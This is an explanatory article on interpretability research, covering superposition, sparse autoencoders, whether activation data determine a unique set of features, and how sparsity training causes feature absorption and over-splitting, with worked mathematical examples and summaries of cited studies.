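# Recovering the Underlying Features of Trained Neural Networks

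## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes an input, such as a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. The network's state after each layer is a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its input, and in a large model each vector has thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens between input and output. Much of their work is breaking these vectors into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents or uses, such as a passage being in French or a line of code containing an error.

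A natural way to divide the vector is into its individual entries, the neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

### Features as directions

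If neurons are the wrong pieces, the usual replacement is directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, every feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the value of that feature on the current input. Researchers also assume that the sum is sparse, meaning nearly all the values fᵢ are zero on any one input. For example, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

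The hypothesis requires only the step from feature values to activation to be linear, so a feature can still be a very complicated function of the text. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Another argument is that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step. But the hypothesis may not hold for every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

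The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues noted that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture, but they had no definition that fully captured the difference. They provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

### Superposition

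A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than m features by using directions that overlap slightly. Because of this overlap, a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still read every feature back to within a stated tolerance.

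Their example of three features in two dimensions shows how this can work. Three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle represent the features. The arrows, w₁, w₂ and w₃, are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, the activation is tw₁, and its dot products with the three arrows are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, which are the exact strengths of the three features.

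This arrangement introduces errors when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right pair at half strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. The arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much.

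Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, for any fixed small overlap allowed between directions, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of the small networks' behaviour carries over to real networks.

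Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the counterexample of two features on perpendicular axes, rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Similarly, a feature can be present even when a linear readout cannot recover it. Suppose two independent on-off features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and each occurs 5% of the time. A ReLU decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder accounts for at most half, however rare the features become.

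### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers know the feature directions in a toy model, but in a trained language model they have to infer them from a large collection of activations. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. Interpretability researchers mostly do it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations using a few active units out of many. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls these units latents. Many other papers call them features, which hides the question of whether a learned unit matches anything in the network. The full set of directions that an SAE learns is its dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width.

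An SAE has two steps. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

aᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion:

x̂ = b + a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + a_F(x)d_F

The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets cᵢ and b are what training adjusts, and F is the width. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average over many activations of

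‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a constant λ. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the latent's direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

There are four common ways to enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty just given grows with the total activation, so training drives weak activations to zero and also shrinks strong ones somewhat. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of k activations per input across a batch, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

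Bricken and colleagues chose this fairly weak method deliberately, because it can handle billions of data points and because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer, so it can extract roughly what the next layer could. Under any of the four rules, though, the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not whether a latent means anything or whether the network uses its direction.

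### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers use two numbers to measure how well an SAE meets its training objective. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of x. Researchers have to read the two together, because an SAE can usually improve its reconstruction by using more active latents. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so the nominal width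 can overstate how many latents a dictionary uses.

Another check is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and see how much worse the network's predictions get. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, kept 79% of the layer's benefit to the predictions, and their widest dictionary kept 94.5%.

None of this tests whether the latents are the right ones. That requires ground-truth features, known in advance because someone built the data from them, and a way of comparing directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute it for every pair of latent and feature, ignoring the sign. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, to pair latents with features one to one in the way that maximizes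 total similarity. The average over the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. A second score, uniqueness, matches each latent to its nearest feature, allowing repeats, and divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. If four latents match features A, A, B and C, uniqueness is three quarters. Their last comparison treats a latent as a detector of a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

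### The first reports of feature splitting

Substantial work on applying SAEs to language models began in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and parallel work by Bricken and colleagues both reported latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of widths from 512 to 131,072 on eight billion activations, and found that latents came in families, which had more members in wider dictionaries.

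Their main example was base64, a scheme for writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. At width 512, one latent fired on base64 text. At 4,096 there were three, and at 16,384 many more. They called this feature splitting. Of the three latents at the middle width, one fired more on letters and one more on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. The split between letters and digits can be explained by the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so a token made of digits is never followed by another, and the digit latent gave digits much less support as the next token. The split therefore matched a real difference in the network's predictions, which is some evidence that it was more than an accident of the method.

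Bricken and colleagues conjectured from such cases that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited width would return. In their account, similar features sit close together in this set, and a narrow dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. If so, the choice of width matters little, since a small dictionary summarises a large one. But they left the question open, partly because the splits did not form a simple tree: latents merged as well as divided. Some features might also form continuous families that no finite list of directions describes uniquely. Splitting could then go on indefinitely, and the "correct number of features" would not be a well-posed question.

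Templeton and colleagues saw splitting again at a much larger scale. One latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The larger dictionaries also contained latents that did not come from splitting. Both had a group of latents for earthquakes, for example, that had no counterpart nearby in the smallest dictionary. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

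Such results do not necessarily show a hierarchy of concepts, with San Francisco at the top and its districts below, because a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one has taken over its content. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe this harmful effect, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. They also report a harmless case of splitting, in which one latent covers words that begin with a capital "L" and another covers words that begin with a lowercase "l".

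### What "true features" can mean

Whether an SAE has found the "true features" depends on which of at least three meanings is intended. The phrase can mean the factors that varied in the world, or in an experimenter's program, and so produced the inputs. It can mean the directions along which the network represents information. It can also mean mechanisms, the separate operations that the network's weights carry out to produce an output.

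The word "the" in a physics text has two generating factors, the word and the subject. The network might represent these with two directions that it adds together, or with a separate direction for each combination. In one of their wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. They suspected that the network does represent at least some of the combinations, because a dedicated direction can predict the next word more precisely than the sum of "words that follow *the*" and "words common in physics". They also conceded that the L1 penalty favours combinations, since one active latent is sparser than two, so a dictionary could have a single latent for a combination that the network represents as a sum. All of these latents promote nouns and noun phrases, and a single piece of the weights could in principle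 do that for every one of them, in which case the numbers of generating factors, directions and mechanisms would all differ.

So evidence that something is a feature in one sense does not show that it is a feature in another. Shi and colleagues distinguish between identifying a direction from samples of activations, showing that intervening on it changes behaviour, and having an account that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Even identifying a direction requires that only one answer fit the activations, and several may fit.

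An SAE can produce interpretable latents that reflect the data rather than anything the network has learned. In an early experiment, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained network, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and then trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many latents were still easy to interpret, each firing on a single token such as "file" or "nature", so finding a latent for a single word is weak evidence about what a network has learned. Most of the other latents made little sense to the researchers, who concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text does by itself. That conclusion seems fair, though it depends on their own reading of the latents.

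Disentanglement research takes the underlying features to be the factors that generated the data. It typically looks for no more factors than the representation has dimensions, and often tries to train the network so that each dimension represents one factor. But superposition lets a network represent many more features than it has dimensions, so a network that gives each feature its own dimension must discard most of them.

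Attribution estimates how much a component contributes to the output on a particular input. For a latent, Templeton and colleagues take the gradient of the output with respect to the activation (how fast the output changes as the activation moves in each direction), take its dot product with the latent's direction, and multiply by how active the latent is. Ablation checks the estimate by setting the latent to zero and running the network again. In their case studies, the attribution and ablation results had a correlation of 0.8.

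In one of those cases, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The two latents with the highest attribution were one for a wish for solitude and one for sadness. When the researchers ranked latents by average activation instead, setting aside those that fire at the start of any text, the solitude latent still came first, but the next were latents for the word "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". Those latents were strongly active but explained little about why the model answered "sad". Attribution of this kind can only rank latents already in the SAE's dictionary, so errors in the SAE carry over to the ranking. Weight decomposition, a newer approach, looks for mechanisms by splitting the network's weights instead of its activations.

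## Whether the data determine a unique set of features

Asking whether an SAE has found the right features only makes sense if one set of features fits the activations better than every other. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different data distributions. In practice they relax this slightly, because the order and scale of the features are always arbitrary. For instance, strength 2 along a direction of length 1 gives the same activation as strength 1 along a direction of length 2.

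One of their examples is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. More flips or a better fitting algorithm would not reveal which pair was used, because the problem lies in the model.

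### Rotated factors

Features have a similar problem. Suppose that two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the activation is the pair (s₁, s₂). The density of the data is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the data is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

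u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Since u² + v² = s₁² + s₂², u and v have the same joint density as s₁ and s₂, so they are also independent and normal. Someone who sees only the cloud cannot tell whether s₁ and s₂ or u and v produced it, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle.

Sparse factors behave differently. Suppose each factor is zero 90% of the time and varies in strength otherwise. Both are zero on 81% of inputs, exactly one is active on 18%, and both are active on 1%. About 95% of the nonzero points therefore lie on an axis, and the scatter plot looks like a cross. If we describe these data with u and v instead, both are nonzero almost every time either factor is active. The average number of nonzero values rises from 0.2 to 0.38, so a preference for sparsity favours the original axes. Correlations alone may not reveal the difference, because u and v are also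 uncorrelated if the factors have mean zero and equal variances.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the general method for recovering independent factors from a mixture. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates Pierre Comon's central theorem about ICA: if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian, independence determines the factors up to order and scale. The proof relies on the fact that two mixtures of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is almost the same model, except that it allows noise and more factors than dimensions. So Comon's theorem does not cover superposition, but it shows that a linear mixture can have a unique solution.

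### Nonlinear mixtures

The data determine much less about the factors when the mixing can be nonlinear. Georges Darmois gave a construction in 1952 that shows why. People's heights and weights are correlated, but each weight can be replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is evenly spread at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together still determine the person's weight. One could instead start with body mass index and add each person's height percentile among people with the same index. This gives a different pair of independent factors, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

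Almost any function of the data can serve as the starting factor, so independence restricts the answer very little. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proves that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, that his 1999 journal article with Pajunen also gives an identifiable version, which strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

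*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem about disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. With two factors, for example, f can transform each factor into a standard Gaussian, rotate the result by 45 degrees and reverse the transformation. A model that generates data from z can be rewritten as one that generates the same data from f(z). A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the two, so if its representation separates the factors in z, it mixes those in f(z).

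Methods could still succeed in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have helpful structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known generating factors. They used six methods, each with six strengths of regularisation (the penalty meant to separate the factors) and 50 random seeds, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a model with a poorly chosen regularisation strength to outscore one with a well-chosen strength.

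The researchers also could not reliably identify the good models without labels, because reconstruction error and other unsupervised scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement also changed. The data sets were simple and the methods were not SAEs, so the percentages may not carry over to SAEs trained on more complex data. But the experiment is good evidence that a method can reach a low training loss without recovering the generating factors.

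SAEs avoid the impossibility results by assuming that features combine linearly in the activations. But the factors in the world that generate the data affect the activations through text and several nonlinear layers, and the assumption does not cover those steps. Even a unique set of directions therefore need not match the generating factors.

### Information that restores uniqueness

Extra information, such as the order of the data in time, can make nonlinear factors identifiable. If each factor's value depends on its own past, and the factors are independent of each other, then one factor's current value must be independent of another's value at every earlier and later moment. This gives many more ways to rule out a false pair of factors than there would be if the data points were unrelated.

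Changes in the distribution help in much the same way. Percentiles calculated from one country's heights and weights would generally not be independent of height in another country, so data from both countries can rule out a false pair that one country's data allow. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a basic version of the proof, in which the data come in known segments, the factors' distributions vary enough between segments, and there are more segments than dimensions. A segment can be a stretch of time, a country, an experimental subject or an environment in which someone has intervened. More generally, any observed variable can replace the segment label, including a class label. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves that each factor can then be recovered, up to an invertible transformation of that factor alone, if the variable affects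 the factors strongly enough and in diverse enough ways.

Another approach is to restrict the mixing function, but the restriction can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a smooth mixing function whose matrix of derivatives is orthogonal everywhere can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. The linear representation hypothesis is also a strong restriction, and ordinary SAE training relies on it. The training loss is computed on separate, unlabelled activations and doesn't use their order, their source or any intervention, so any guarantee of uniqueness has to come from linearity and sparsity.

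### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Suppose n features share m dimensions, where n > m, and at most k features are active on any input. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and f the list of feature values, so that each data vector is x = Wf. We need to establish both that x determines f when W is known and that many samples of x determine W.

If W is known, a sufficient condition is the lower restricted isometry property, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, define as follows. There is a constant γ greater than 0 such that

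‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

In other words, no combination of up to 2k feature directions comes close to cancelling out. The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose that two codes f and g each have at most k nonzero entries and give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so

‖f − g‖ ≤ (1/γ)‖Wf − Wg‖ = 0

and the codes are the same. The inequality also limits the effect of small errors. If the two activations differ by ε, the codes differ by at most ε/γ.

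The three arrows at 120 degrees from the previous section satisfy this condition for k = 1. The squared length of aw₁ + bw₂ is a² + b² − ab, which is never less than half of a² + b², so γ can be 1/√2. The condition fails for k = 2 because the three arrows sum to zero, so features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1. If strengths cannot be negative, any activation has only one code with at most two active features, even though the condition still fails. So the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary.

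Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once m exceeds a constant times k log(n/k), so n can be far larger than m if k is small.

Finding W as well is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that different codes with at most k active features always give different activations. They call this the spark condition, and it follows from the lower restricted isometry property. They ask how much data is needed to rule out every other dictionary of the same width that reconstructs the data exactly from codes with at most k active features.

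For k = 1, one sample of each feature is enough. Each sample lies along a single feature direction, and any other dictionary that fits the data must also reproduce it with a single direction. If that dictionary used the same direction for two features, those features would be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So it has a different direction for each feature, and the two dictionaries differ only in order and scale.

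When each sample has two active features (k = 2), the samples with features 1 and 2 active fill a plane, and the samples with features 1 and 3 active fill another. Any other dictionary that fits the data must reproduce both planes, and the line where they meet is the direction of feature 1. Hillar and Sommer extend this argument to larger k. They prove that k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k active features determine the dictionary with probability one. If each sample's set is chosen at random instead, taking (k + 1)/β times as many samples as there are possible sets keeps the chance of failure to about β.

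The required number of samples grows quickly with the number of features and how many are active at a time. With 100 features and 3 active, there are 161,700 possible sets of active features, and the theorem requires 646,800 samples. With 16,384 features and 50 active, there are about 10¹⁴⁶ sets, more than any training run could cover. Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with fewer samples than their bounds require, and also with noisy measurements. The theorem shows that the data can determine a unique set of features even when they are in superposition, but it cannot guarantee this for the activations of a real language model.

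Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary by whether its directions look meaningful. In an experiment they describe, researchers compressed small patches of natural images with a random matrix and trained a dictionary on the compressed data. The learned directions looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the learned codes with the original patches, they recovered the edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images.

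### Where the conditions can fail

The proofs require strict sparsity. Under the spark condition, every 2k directions must be linearly independent, so k can be at most half the number of dimensions. If more features are active, different codes can produce the same activation. Features that are active on nearly every input are also a problem, because they count toward this limit each time and do not leave the empty regions that made the axes visible in the example of the cross.

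The active features also need to occur in varied enough combinations. If features 1 and 2 always occur together with independently varying strengths, the data determine the plane they span, but any two directions in the plane describe it equally well. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, only the sum of their directions appears in the data, and one latent reproduces it perfectly. Peng and colleagues cite exactly co-occurring features as a case no method could separate. A weaker dependence can also cause problems, because when one feature never occurs without another, a latent for the pair can be sparser than two separate latents.

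The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the researcher knows k. If an SAE is limited to fewer active latents than there are active features, the true dictionary can no longer reconstruct the data, and merged directions may do better. If it is allowed too many, the constraint becomes too weak. At the extreme, when m latents can be active, any m independent directions reconstruct every activation. The classical results compare only dictionaries of the same width, so they do not explain what should happen as an SAE grows. Peng and colleagues address that question with theorems about what they call atomic features.

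Finally, each feature must have one direction. If a feature's values fill a circle in a plane, a dictionary can cover the circle with 5 directions or 50, starting from any angle, so there is no unique set of directions to recover.

### Finding the unique answer

Even if only one dictionary is optimal, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer leave this problem open, noting that dictionary learning is typically non-convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best. The many unused latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary are a likely symptom. The smaller dictionaries had a lower share of unused latents, about 2% with 1 million latents and 35% with 4 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of unused latents, so at least part of the problem probably comes from training rather than a shortage of features.

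An SAE also has an amortisation gap, a loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse code, which better training cannot remove. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input, whereas an SAE amortises the search by learning one quick encoder to use on every input.

The three arrows show how the gap arises. Suppose a latent's activation, ReLU(e · x + c), should equal the strength of feature 1. For this to hold when feature 1 occurs alone at any strength, e · w₁ must be 1 and c must be 0. For it to hold when feature 1 occurs with either feature 2 or feature 3, e · w₂ and e · w₃ must both be 0. The three dot products would then sum to 1, but they must sum to 0 because the arrows sum to zero. No encoder of this form can therefore get every case right, although a search over nonnegative codes would find the correct strengths each time.

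O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear step and one nonlinearity must have an amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be active together, and sparse recovery is possible in principle. The gap arises because the encoder's values before the nonlinearity can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation has dimensions. The theorem is about recovering all sufficiently sparse inputs, so the average error could still be small if features rarely occur together. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

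O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with other methods on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where 3 features were active at a time. They scored the recovered feature values and directions with versions of the mean correlation coefficient. When the methods had to learn both, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE on the values and about 10% higher on the directions. Even when the researchers supplied the true directions, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was larger in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. These results suggest that a weak encoder can make the learned directions less accurate, as well as the feature values. However, the artificial features were uncorrelated, and the researchers did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

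They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. An encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed the activations slightly better than an ordinary SAE, with an average of 31 active latents instead of 36. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would fire. These predictions had a median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding, the best method on the artificial data, also scored about 0.6, which the researchers attributed to poor tuning. They could not explain why the larger encoder did so well.

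O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not require simple encoders. But the interpretability scores do not show whether a more powerful encoder is safe to use, because a latent could be easy to describe and still match nothing the network itself can access. Bricken and colleagues had this worry about powerful methods.

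## How sparsity training breaks general features apart

Better encoders and optimisation help only if the dictionary with the lowest training loss contains the right features. That dictionary often lacks them when features form a hierarchy, meaning that one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent). For example, every dog is an animal, and the word "short" always starts with S. In such cases, an SAE can lower its loss by breaking up the parent feature.

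### How absorption lowers the loss

Suppose that "animal" is active on 30% of inputs and "dog" on half of those. Then 15% of inputs contain a dog, 15% contain some other animal and 70% contain no animal. Let the directions of "animal" and "dog" be perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and let each feature have strength 1 whenever it is active. The activation is p + c for a dog, p for any other animal and zero otherwise.

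A faithful dictionary has an "animal" latent with direction p, active on 30% of inputs, and a "dog" latent with direction c, active on 15%. It reconstructs every activation exactly, and its L0 is 0.45.

Another dictionary reconstructs the data equally well with fewer active latents. One latent has direction p but fires only on animals other than dogs, and the other has direction p + c and fires on dogs. At most one latent fires on each input, so L0 falls to 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The first latent still looks like an "animal" latent, but its recall is 50% because it misses every dog. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern, because ReLU((p − c) · x) is 1 when x = p and 0 when x = p + c.

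The L1 cost falls too. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's direction, and p + c has length √2, so the average costs are:

faithful: 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.45

absorbing: 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.36

These dictionaries are the two ends of a continuous range. If the parent has strength s and the child has strength t, then for any δ between 0 and 1

sp + tc = (s − δt)p + t(c + δp)

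The right-hand side moves a share δ of the parent's direction into the child's latent and lowers the parent latent's activation to compensate. On a dog, where s and t are both 1, the L1 penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Training can therefore move in small steps from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one without raising the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty on the activations alone, which falls at a constant rate equal to how often the parent and child occur together.

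Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not rule this out. It requires samples of every possible set of active features, and sets that include "dog" without "animal" never occur.

Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two features. A shortage of latents cannot explain the absorption, because the SAE had one for every feature.

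Absorption is often partial. A latent cannot have a negative activation, so the identity works only if s is at least δt, and full absorption leaves errors when the parent's strength varies. In a version of the experiment with slightly varying strengths, the parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent occurred alone at strength 1, but only 0.22 when the child was also present. With the child present and the parent at strength 0.75, the activation was zero. Absorption also occurred when the hierarchy had some exceptions. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the activation of the parent's latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present.

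Absorption helps a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, stay within its limit on active latents. The researchers tested one with a limit of 2 on twelve features. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. A faithful dictionary would need 2.14 active latents on average, above the limit, while an absorbing one would need 1.90. The SAE learned a clear absorption pattern.

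### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test of absorption in real language models because researchers know the first letter of every token. Chanin and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and the researchers recorded the model's activation at the new word's token.

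Their baseline was a linear probe for each letter, a classifier trained on labelled activations to find the direction that best separates tokens starting with that letter from the rest. They compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. No SAE matched the probes' F1 score on held-out tokens. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, with the reverse at high L0. The probes were trained with labels, so the gap does not prove absorption, but it shows that the activations contained letter information that the best single latents missed.

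In an SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for "short" and its variants did, and that latent carried the information that the token starts with S. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

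The researchers then ablated each latent in turn and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe before ablating it. This is strong evidence that, for this word, the model's knowledge of the first letter passed through the "short" latent.

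To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first identify a letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only k latents. They add latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, do not count as absorption. They then look for tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. Such a token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest estimated ablation effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

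Absorption appeared in every SAE tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs, L1 SAEs trained for the study on two other small models (Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B), and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher for wider SAEs and for those with a lower L0. Both trends fit the derivation, since a wider dictionary has more latents to spare for specific words, and a lower L0 makes keeping one fewer latent active matter more. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers.

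The measure probably undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the token where it makes its prediction, so ablations at the original word have little effect.

Imperfect recall also makes it harder to control a model. The researchers tried to change the predicted letter by zeroing the true letter's latent and activating another letter's. This often worked with the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, but the averages hid that the prediction changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. The edits worked better with narrower SAEs, which is consistent with their lower absorption rates. But a parent latent that is missing at one width can sometimes return in a wider dictionary, so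 the effect of width on general features is not simple.

### Over-splitting

A parent feature can also split so completely that no general latent remains. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes "feature over-splitting", in which an SAE learns many more than two latents for a property with only two values.

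One study examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Three properties describe each sentence: the two names and their order, which has only two possible values. For each value of each property, the researchers averaged the activations of sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Three of the resulting directions, one per property, were enough to approximate each activation well. Swapping one direction for another also changed the model's answer as intended in more than 80% of cases. Two directions were therefore enough to represent the order of the names.

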